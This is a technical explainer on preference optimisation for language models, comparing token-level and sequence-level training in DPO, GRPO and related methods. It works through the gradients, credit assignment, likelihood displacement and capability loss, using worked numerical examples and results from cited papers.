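# Token-level and sequence-level preference optimisation: capability loss from whole-response fine-tuning and the case for localised updates

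## From a judgement on a whole answer to a change in the model

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about its answers. Developers use these methods after training the model to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, fine-tuning it on example conversations. A person, another model or an automatic checker compares or scores several responses to the same prompt, and training makes the better responses more probable and the worse ones less so.

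The judgement covers a whole response, but the model produces that response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A response of five hundred tokens may be judged bad because of a single one, such as a wrong digit, yet the standard methods train on all five hundred. Preference training also sometimes makes models worse at arithmetic or coding, an unintended capability loss that researchers often call the alignment tax. It is not obvious whether applying one judgement to every token causes this loss, or whether confining the update to a few tokens prevents it, because the loss does not always appear and some methods that train on every token cause very little of it.

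### The probability of a response

A token position is one place in a response together with all the text before it. At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the response so far, $z_v$ the logit of token $v$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit drops to 1, they become about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Changing one logit changes all three probabilities because they share a denominator.

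The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what came before, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the response has $T$ tokens and the model gives the token at position $t$ the probability $p_t$, then

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T$$

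The code in Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from his course on training from human feedback, computes a response's log-probability in a few lines. It runs the model once over the text, converts the logits to log-probabilities, selects the value for the token that occurs at each position, and adds up the values for the response, leaving out the prompt. Logarithms are needed in practice because the product of many probabilities is extremely small. Two hundred tokens with probability one half each have a joint probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, whereas their logarithms sum to about −139. This sum is also how a judgement on the whole response affects each of its tokens.

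### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses that people wrote or selected. The loss is minus the log-probability of the example, so training raises the probability of every token in it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, describes supervised fine-tuning and the preference methods with the same formula. Each method takes the direction that would make each token more probable, multiplies it by a coefficient, and averages the results over tokens. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but in preference training it varies and can be negative, so the update can lower a token's probability as well as raise it.

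The model that comes out of supervised fine-tuning is normally the starting point for preference training. Developers also keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which they measure later changes. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

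The divergence measures how much more probable, on average, the trained model makes its own sampled responses than the reference model does. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. It is an average over particular prompts, so a small value on chat prompts does not rule out a large change on mathematical ones.

Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ to human comparisons, then searches for the model that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The number beta sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their starting point is the known exact solution of that search:

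$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add to one. The formula gives a feel for beta. If one response has a reward one point above another's, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds between them by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when beta is 1 and about 22,000 when beta is 0.1.

Solving the same formula for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depend only on the difference of their rewards. The prompt term therefore cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from preference pairs. This is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

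$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma(\beta m)\right], \qquad m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$$

Here $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set of preference pairs $\mathcal{D}$, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. At the start the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training adds 2 to the chosen response's log-probability and takes 3 from the rejected one's, the margin is 5, and with beta at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47. If the log-probabilities instead fall by 4 for the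 chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, the loss is exactly the same. The loss can therefore improve while the chosen response becomes less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

In DPO, beta controls the model's distance from the reference less directly than its origin suggests. Lambert's *Lecture 6* explains that a large beta usually keeps the model near the reference, while a small one leaves it free to move away and over-optimise. But DPO does not measure the KL divergence during training. Its loss uses only the reference model's log-probabilities for the responses in the dataset, and has no term for any other prompt. This matters for capability loss because the abilities at risk are often ones that the preference data do not exercise.

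### GRPO

DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed collection of pairs. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, uses on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model as it currently stands. For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ responses, and a reward model or an automatic checker gives each response $y_i$ one score $R_i$. The advantage of a response is its score standardised within the group:

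$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose one of four responses is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Basic GRPO assigns each response's advantage to every token in it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the earlier method on which GRPO builds, trains a second network of similar size to estimate an advantage for each token. GRPO avoids the memory and computation that this network needs.

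Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a lone success among 64 samples receives an advantage of 7.9, far more than a success on a question that the model gets right half the time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a difficulty bias. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes a drawback of removing the division, which is that the questions the model almost never solves may be the most useful for training. When all the scores in a group are equal, the formula gives zero over zero. Implementations then set the advantage to zero (Shen, Luo and colleagues, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026), so the reward term for that prompt contributes nothing.

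Training maximises this objective:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\bar{u}_1 + \dots + \bar{u}_G}{G}\right], \qquad \bar{u}_i = \frac{u_{i,1} + \dots + u_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in response $y_i$, and each token contributes

$$u_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ c_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\right) - \beta\, k_{i,t}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older model that generated the sample. It starts at 1 and drifts as training takes several steps on one batch. Clipping limits this drift by using $c_{i,t}$, which is the same ratio held between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the reward term stops raising the probability of a token in a good response once it has risen by more than 20 per cent, and stops lowering the probability of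 a token in a bad response once it has fallen by more than 20 per cent. The term $k_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at that token.

Here, beta multiplies an explicit penalty, $k_{i,t}$, which DPO lacks. The penalty is optional, and *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to diverge far from the initial model.

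### Measuring general capabilities

"General capabilities" in this literature means, in practice, scores on a handful of public tests. Four of them recur.

- MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and leans heavily on stored knowledge.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic; graders check the final number.
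- IFEval tests obedience to instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.
- HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions, and a solution counts if it passes a set of unit tests.

A capability loss is a lower score, after training, on a test of something the training was not meant to change. IFEval, which tests instruction-following, does not quite fit this definition because many developers use preference training partly to improve that skill.

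No single test is enough to detect a loss of capability. *DeepSeekMath* describes an experiment on further pretraining, not preference optimisation, in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 25.0 per cent on HumanEval after training on code. Training it next on mathematics lowered that score to 12.2 per cent, the same as before the extra code training. Its MMLU score rose from 25.0 to 36.2 per cent during the mathematics stage, so MMLU alone would have shown a clear gain. Training on code and mathematics together gave 29.3 per cent on HumanEval, so the data schedule was at least partly responsible for the drop.

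### Four meanings of "token-level"

Papers on these methods often contrast "token-level" with "sequence-level" training, but they use the terms for four different design choices. Much of the apparent disagreement between the papers comes from this inconsistent usage.

The way the loss is averaged determines how much each token counts. GRPO averages within each response before averaging over the group, so a token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token one. The "token-level loss" in *DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight, although all tokens in a response still share the same advantage. Adding this loss raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 41 to 42, but the developers valued it more for making training steadier.

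The ratio unit is the stretch of text over which the method computes and clips $\rho$, which in GRPO is a single token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that one sampled token is too little to correct for the drift between the old and new model, and that this adds noise that builds up over long responses. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. In their experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more efficiently. This result concerns stability and doesn't show which tokens deserved the reward. They also describe a variant that keeps the whole-response ratio but allows a different advantage for each token, so a developer can choose the units for the ratio and the advantage independently.

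Credit assignment means working out which tokens were responsible for the verdict and dividing the advantage accordingly. PPO attempts this with its second network. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version of GRPO in which another model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores of the steps that end at or after that token. Shen and colleagues consider basic GRPO's uniform advantage a defect because it applies part of the update to uninformative tokens and dilutes the signal at the decisive ones.

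Position selection determines which tokens the loss includes. A well-known example, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), restricts the update to high-entropy positions, where the model spreads its probability over several possible next tokens. Shen and colleagues report that training on this minority of tokens matches or beats training on every token, whereas training only on the lowest-entropy positions makes results worse.

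| Method | Averaging of the loss | Ratio unit | Credit within a response | Positions trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none; sum over tokens | no clipped ratio | uniform | all |
| GRPO | per response, then group | token | uniform | all |
| DAPO | all tokens in the group | token | uniform | all |
| GSPO | per response, then group | whole response | uniform | all |
| HISPO | by segment weight | segment | more to high-entropy segments | all |

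The last row shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of these choices. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) cuts each response into segments at peaks of entropy and computes one ratio per segment. Lai-Dang and Shin present their comparison with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO as one of ratio units, but their method also gives high-entropy segments a larger share of the advantage. Either change could explain its gain of 3.75 percentage points over GRPO on the AIME 2025 competition, and so could the longer responses that the model learned to write. Lai-Dang and Shin caution that their training diagnostics do not establish segmentation as the cause.

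Capability loss mainly concerns credit assignment and position selection. DPO, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO all make whole-response updates, so every token carries the training signal, regardless of how the method averages the loss or defines its probability ratio. A localised update confines the signal to selected positions or concentrates it there. It often also changes the model less overall, and some localised methods use different data or add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Any of these differences could explain why a localised method preserves a GSM8K score, so attributing the result to localisation requires an experiment that holds the others fixed.

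## How one verdict is spread over every token

Training updates a model using the gradient of its loss, so the gradient shows how a single verdict affects each token. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. A small step along $g_t$ makes the token at position $t$ more probable in that context, and a small step in the opposite direction makes it less probable.

### The DPO gradient

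The reference model never changes, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient. For one preference pair, the chain rule gives the direction in which DPO moves the parameters:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = w\left[\left(g^{w}_1 + \dots + g^{w}_{T_w}\right) - \left(g^{l}_1 + \dots + g^{l}_{T_l}\right)\right], \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The superscript $w$ marks the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one, with $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens respectively. The multiplier $w$ varies from pair to pair. When beta is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.05 at a margin of zero and about 0.0007 at a margin of 50, so pairs that the model already separates widely have little effect. Within a pair the multiplier is constant, so every token of the chosen response has the coefficient $+w$ and every token of the rejected response has $-w$.

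These terms cancel until the two responses first differ, because the same tokens follow the same text and so have identical gradients. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO*, a study of preference training for structured data, that cancellation is not guaranteed after that. Even where both responses use the same words, those words follow different text, so their gradients generally differ.

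Suppose the prompt is to compute 17 × 6 + 5. The chosen answer is "17 × 6 = 102, so the total is 107", and the rejected answer is identical except that it ends in 108. If each digit is a token, the terms for every token before the last digit cancel in the DPO loss. DPO raises the probability of the 7 and lowers that of the 8, and the only other remaining terms are for the end-of-response marker after each digit. The update is almost as local as the error, even though the preference label doesn't identify where the error is.

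Now suppose the rejected answer makes the same mistake in different words: "Six times 17 is 102. Adding 5 gives 108". The responses differ from the first token, so nothing cancels exactly. Counting each word, digit and punctuation mark as one token, the rejected answer has 15 tokens, and only the final 8 is wrong. The other 14, including those in the correct product 102, have the same coefficient as the 8, $-w$. The chosen answer also contains 102, with coefficient $+w$, but it follows different text there, so the two effects only partly cancel.

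DPO also penalises valid steps that follow from an early mistake. If the rejected answer gives the product as 112 and then correctly adds 5 to get 117, DPO penalises the addition as well as the wrong product. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that during DPO training the first token of a wrong stretch of text typically had a low probability, while the tokens after it had notably higher ones because they followed naturally from the wrong start. They argue that penalising the later tokens equally hard may be a mistake, since those tokens often keep the text locally coherent.

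Ordinary preference data are more like the reworded example than the one with a single changed digit. Jiang and colleagues note that people or models usually write the chosen and rejected responses separately, so many differences between them are stylistic or irrelevant to the verdict.

### The GRPO gradient

In GRPO the single number is the advantage. At the first update on a batch the probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Leaving out the KL penalty and the division by length, the gradient for one prompt is

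$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i\left(g_{i,1} + \dots + g_{i,n_i}\right)$$

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that every token in a response has the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end. At every position, the reward still to come is the same final score, and GRPO subtracts a group mean that it computes once per prompt. If a response succeeds because of one good step in the middle, its preamble and filler get the same advantage as that step. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, but the result also holds for the standard formula, because the division rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor.

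Giving tokens different advantages requires an estimate, at each token, of how likely the response is to succeed given the text so far. If that chance stays at 25 per cent through an opening sentence and jumps to 90 per cent after a key substitution, the substitution deserves the credit. GRPO estimates the chance of success only from the prompt, whereas PPO uses a second network to estimate it at each token.

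If two of eight responses are correct, the success rate is the same as in the earlier example of one correct response in four, so the advantages are again about +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one, and they add up to zero. If all eight responses have the same length and open with the same sentence, the pushes on that sentence cancel, much as the pushes on a shared prefix do in DPO. But basic GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so unequal lengths break the cancellation. If the correct responses have 100 tokens and the wrong ones 200, the net push on the shared sentence is upwards, and if the lengths are reversed it is downwards, even though the sentence made no difference to the outcome.

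Often only some of the responses share an opening. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that the combined update then treats the opening as if its reward were the average for the responses that begin with it. An opening shared by the two correct responses and two wrong ones has an average reward of 0.5, which gives an advantage of +0.58. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight, as in DAPO, and that training makes one update per batch. Shared openings were very common when Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

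GRPO does some credit assignment by comparing responses, although Mishra and colleagues' theorem shows that it can't do so within a single response. The comparison is crude because the responses must begin with exactly the same tokens and each average comes from only a few samples. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, the update makes the first three tokens of a high-scoring response less probable because the responses that share them scored poorly on average.

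A correct step that appears only in failed responses is penalised each time, with no positive coefficient to offset the penalties. If three of the six wrong answers set up the right equation but then make an arithmetic error, while both correct answers use another method, the equation receives a coefficient of −0.58 three times. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found signs of harm from such penalties in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled eight responses, made a single GRPO update from the same starting parameters, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. For many questions it barely increased, or it fell. The smallest changes came on questions where the failed responses were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format.

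When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties by setting negative advantages to zero, the gains on many of these questions were several times larger. Yet a model trained this way throughout did 1.3 per cent worse on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO. Penalising failed responses helped overall, even though it also penalised correct steps.

A shared advantage can also reinforce a mistake. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query that is right except for one column name. Training combined several rewards, including one for format and one for the query's result, and the other rewards outweighed the penalty for the wrong result. The advantage was therefore positive for the whole query, and the update reinforced the wrong column name along with the rest of the query.

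### How much of the text is informative

If most tokens in a response have little to do with the verdict, uniform coefficients direct much of the training signal at text that does not matter. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies. They found that 69 token types (distinct vocabulary entries) made up 55.1 per cent of all response tokens and 85.9 per cent of the tokens shared by the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. A similar list from their training data consists of words such as "the" and "of", punctuation, spaces and formatting marks.

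To test whether these tokens indicate which reply people preferred, they gave edited replies to PairRM, an existing model that compares two responses, and checked its choices against the human labels. Random guessing would match the labels 50 per cent of the time.

| Text given to the comparison model | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |
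| Frequent tokens removed | 61.4% |
| Same number of tokens removed at random | 56.67% |

The 51.7 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because PairRM cannot sensibly judge a string of commas and articles. Saini and colleagues caution that editing removes length, context and coherence. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because both kinds of edited text have lost the same number of tokens. Removing the frequent tokens lowered agreement less, which suggests that they hold less of the preference signal, but agreement still fell by 6.4 points. The audit also classifies vocabulary entries rather than positions. "Can" is on the published list, yet the choice between "can" and "cannot" may decide whether a piece of medical advice is safe. Saini and colleagues later use the list to mask tokens during training.

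*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to assign a reward to each token in 1,000 samples from an instruction-following dataset and a question-answering one. In the chosen instruction-following responses, 35.6 per cent of the tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the total reward. These scores are only another model's estimates of which tokens matter. Even if they are accurate, most of the reward is spread over about a third of the tokens, whereas the error in the sum was a single digit.

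The tokens that matter are easier to count in structured output, because a scoring rule determines which ones they are. Fodeh and colleagues trained models to write records in JSON, a text format full of brackets, quotation marks and field names. On average, only 20.0 per cent of the tokens in their dataset of messages between patients and clinicians, and 13.4 per cent in their dataset of scientific texts, encoded something the scoring rule checked, such as a label or a link between records. A rejected output might differ from the chosen one by a single label. If that label is in the first of ten records, nearly all of the output comes after it and contributes to the gradient.

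They call this gradient dilution: much of DPO's update can go to tokens that do not determine whether the record is correct. When they measured the gradients during training, DPO and several of its variants put a visible share on brackets and field names. If the model is unsure about a correct label that comes before the first difference between the two responses, DPO does nothing to make it more certain, because the label appears in both responses and its contribution cancels.

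### What equal coefficients do not settle

Counting tokens overstates the dilution because, as Saini and colleagues write, "Equal coefficients do not imply equal gradients." The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This is 0.001 for a closing bracket with probability 0.999 and 0.7 for a label with probability 0.3, so the label's gradient is 700 times as large even though both tokens have the same coefficient. A model that has already learned the JSON format will therefore change little at most brackets.

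This helps only to the extent that a token's improbability matches its importance. The factor is large for an unusual but correct phrase in a rejected response, and small for a wrong digit to which the model assigned a probability of 95 per cent. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a related effect in GRPO, where incorrect responses to which the model assigns low probability have a disproportionately large influence on the update. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found is more encouraging, because the low-probability token at the start of a wrong stretch is often the one that should be penalised.

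A stronger defence of uniform credit comes from the theory of policy gradients, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes GRPO. The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, multiplies every token's gradient by the final reward. Mishra and colleagues explain why this gives the right update on average, and why subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the token just chosen leaves that average unchanged. Suppose the model writes "so" 60 per cent of the time and "thus" 40 per cent of the time, and the choice has no effect on the answer. Reinforcing "so" raises its logit by 0.4 units, and reinforcing "thus" lowers the logit of "so" by 0.6. The average change to that logit is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Over many samples, the effects on irrelevant tokens cancel out, leaving only those on tokens that change the outcome.

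With few samples, chance associations between words and correct answers do not average out. If the only two correct answers in a group happen to use "thus", the update makes "thus" more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes the high variance of REINFORCE to giving every token the same signal, whatever it contributed. The same noise can also count against useful steps. Suppose four of eight responses contain a step that raises the chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent. In about 8 per cent of such groups, all four will fail while at least one of the others succeeds, and the update will make the useful step less probable.

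The guarantee also requires that the responses come from the current model and that the plain estimator is used unmodified. Basic DPO does not meet the first condition because it trains on fixed pairs. GRPO meets the conditions only approximately, because clipping and dividing by response length both change the estimator.

For DPO the corresponding argument is that the model learns token-level credit without being told to. A trained model and its reference model together define an implicit reward for each token:

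$$\hat{r}_t = \beta \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the trained model gives the token at position $t$, and $q_t$ is the probability that the reference model gives it. These rewards add up to the score that DPO gives the whole response. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a separate decision and proves that rewards of this form can represent any per-token reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to changes that leave the preferences the same. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result and use it to select tokens for training.

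Giving every token in a response the same coefficient can still produce uneven credit, because training covers many pairs. A neutral phrase appears in both chosen and rejected responses, so its updates roughly cancel, while a factual error appears mainly in rejected ones. A single label can't identify the token at fault, because a penalty of 1 on the first token gives the same total as a penalty of 1 on the last. Only comparisons with responses that begin the same way and end differently can show that the last token was at fault.

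Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative, and say that the training data determine how close the learned credit comes to the true reward.

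Later work found the implicit rewards less dependable. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots them for one response pair and concludes that DPO is less precise at the token level than a variant that emphasises the words that differ. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, cite earlier evidence that the implicit rewards can overweight punctuation and line breaks. In their own DPO runs, the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in training had only limited overlap with those at the end. They attribute the noise to the early stage of training, and their results suggest that the ranking settles later. They acknowledge that other ways of dividing the total among tokens would fit the preferences equally well.

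So DPO can learn which tokens matter, but averaging over pairs removes only the differences that are unrelated to the verdict. If the chosen responses in a dataset also tend to use more bullet points, the model will learn to favour bullet points, however many pairs it sees. Neither this argument nor the one about policy gradients covers prompts outside the training data. A model could learn exactly which digit was wrong and still get worse at another task, because the same updates changed parameters it uses for both.

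## Why pushing a rejected answer down moves other probabilities

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so an update that makes one answer less probable must make others more probable. Preference losses such as DPO's do not specify which answers gain probability, so that depends on the softmax function, which links the probabilities of the tokens at a single position, and on the model's parameters, which all positions share. As a result, an update can lower the probability of the chosen answer along with that of the rejected one, and raise the probability of an answer that appears nowhere in the training data.

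### One token position

Suppose the model has four possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and training pushes down the third. A gradient step of size $\eta$ against token $y$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\, p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

The other logits rise in proportion to the probabilities their tokens already have. A step of size 1 gives:

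| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.26 |
| C (pushed down) | 0.08 | −0.92 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.01 |

Only A gains probability, and its gain equals the combined loss of B, C and D. The logits of B and D also rise, but the softmax denominator grows by a factor of 1.55, so a token's probability rises only if its logit increases by more than log 1.55, about 0.44.

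Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove, for a softmax layer on top of fixed features, that the token under pressure always loses and the most probable of the others always gains. The fate of the remaining tokens depends on the shape of the distribution. For a very small step, a token $v$ other than $y$ gains only if

$$p_v > \left(p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots\right) - p_y$$

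In the example the right-hand side is 0.38, so B loses probability from the start. If the model spreads its probability evenly, the right-hand side is zero and every other token gains. Every other token also gains when training pushes down the most likely token. A unit step against A gives probabilities of about 0.44, 0.44, 0.09 and 0.02 for A, B, C and D. The squeeze is strongest when the distribution is sharply peaked and the rejected token is already improbable. Although D starts at only 0.02, a unit step against it lowers B from 0.30 to 0.25.

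This matters for the choice of training data. Rejected responses written by people or other models often contain tokens that are improbable under the model being trained, whereas on-policy responses consist mostly of probable ones. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason DPO tends to work better with on-policy data.

To see whether the effect occurs in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on samples of 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these became less probable during DPO. The lost probability went to the tokens the model already favoured. In one run, the summed log-probability of the top token at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Those tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest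 that this concentration of probability explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

### Why raising the chosen answer does not always help

DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If the chosen and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position, after the same text, this cancels the side effects of pushing the rejected token down, because raising a token lowers all the other logits in proportion to their probabilities and lowering a token does the reverse. This leaves an increase in the chosen token's logit and an equal decrease in the rejected token's, so the chosen token always gains probability in this calculation. With B chosen and C rejected, a unit step gives probabilities of about 0.41, 0.56, 0.02 and 0.01.

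But the calculation assumes that training can change each logit independently. In a real model, the logits at all positions depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers one token's logit also changes logits in other contexts. Ren and Sutherland point out that the cancellation fails when the chosen and rejected tokens follow dissimilar text, as most tokens in separately written responses do.

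Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a general condition for the chosen response to gain. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the sum of its token gradients, and $g_l$ the same for the rejected response. After one small DPO step the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

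where $C$ is a positive number that combines the step size with DPO's multiplier. The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If it is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, the push against the rejected response lowers the chosen one by more than the direct push raises it.

Suppose $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and the inner product is 5. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes by $-C$ and that of the rejected response by $-4C$. Both responses become less probable, but the margin grows by $3C$, so the loss improves. If the two squared lengths were swapped, both responses would become more probable. The chosen response rises and the rejected one falls, as intended, only when the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths. Yuan and colleagues use the term "gradient entanglement" for the way each response's change depends on the other's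 gradient. They often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which makes a joint fall more likely.

Some overlap is common. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, measured the inner product on test pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found it positive in 71.4 per cent of them. A positive value means that pushing down the rejected response also works against the chosen one, though this alone doesn't make the chosen response's probability fall. In one of their examples, the chosen response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected response is nearly the same sentence without "the protagonist".

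The overlap can also change during training. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived the same condition and tracked its terms while training a model with half a billion parameters. The probability of the chosen responses rose slowly and then fell, as $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$ went from positive to negative.

Updates on other training pairs can also lower the probability of a chosen response, even when an update on its own pair would raise it. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair, and the chosen response became more probable while the rejected one became less so. When they took one step on a batch of related pairs, many of the chosen responses became less probable.

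### Displacement with a single token

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues introduced the term likelihood displacement and showed that it doesn't require long responses or a large dataset. They gave each model a statement and asked it to say in one word whether it agreed. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of replies, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token at the start and at its lowest point.

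| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

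Both tokens follow the same text here, so the free-logit calculation predicts that the chosen token should gain probability. This prediction fails because the model computes every logit from the same hidden vector $h$, which it derives from the text so far. Each token's logit is the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector, called its unembedding, so changing $h$ moves every logit at once.

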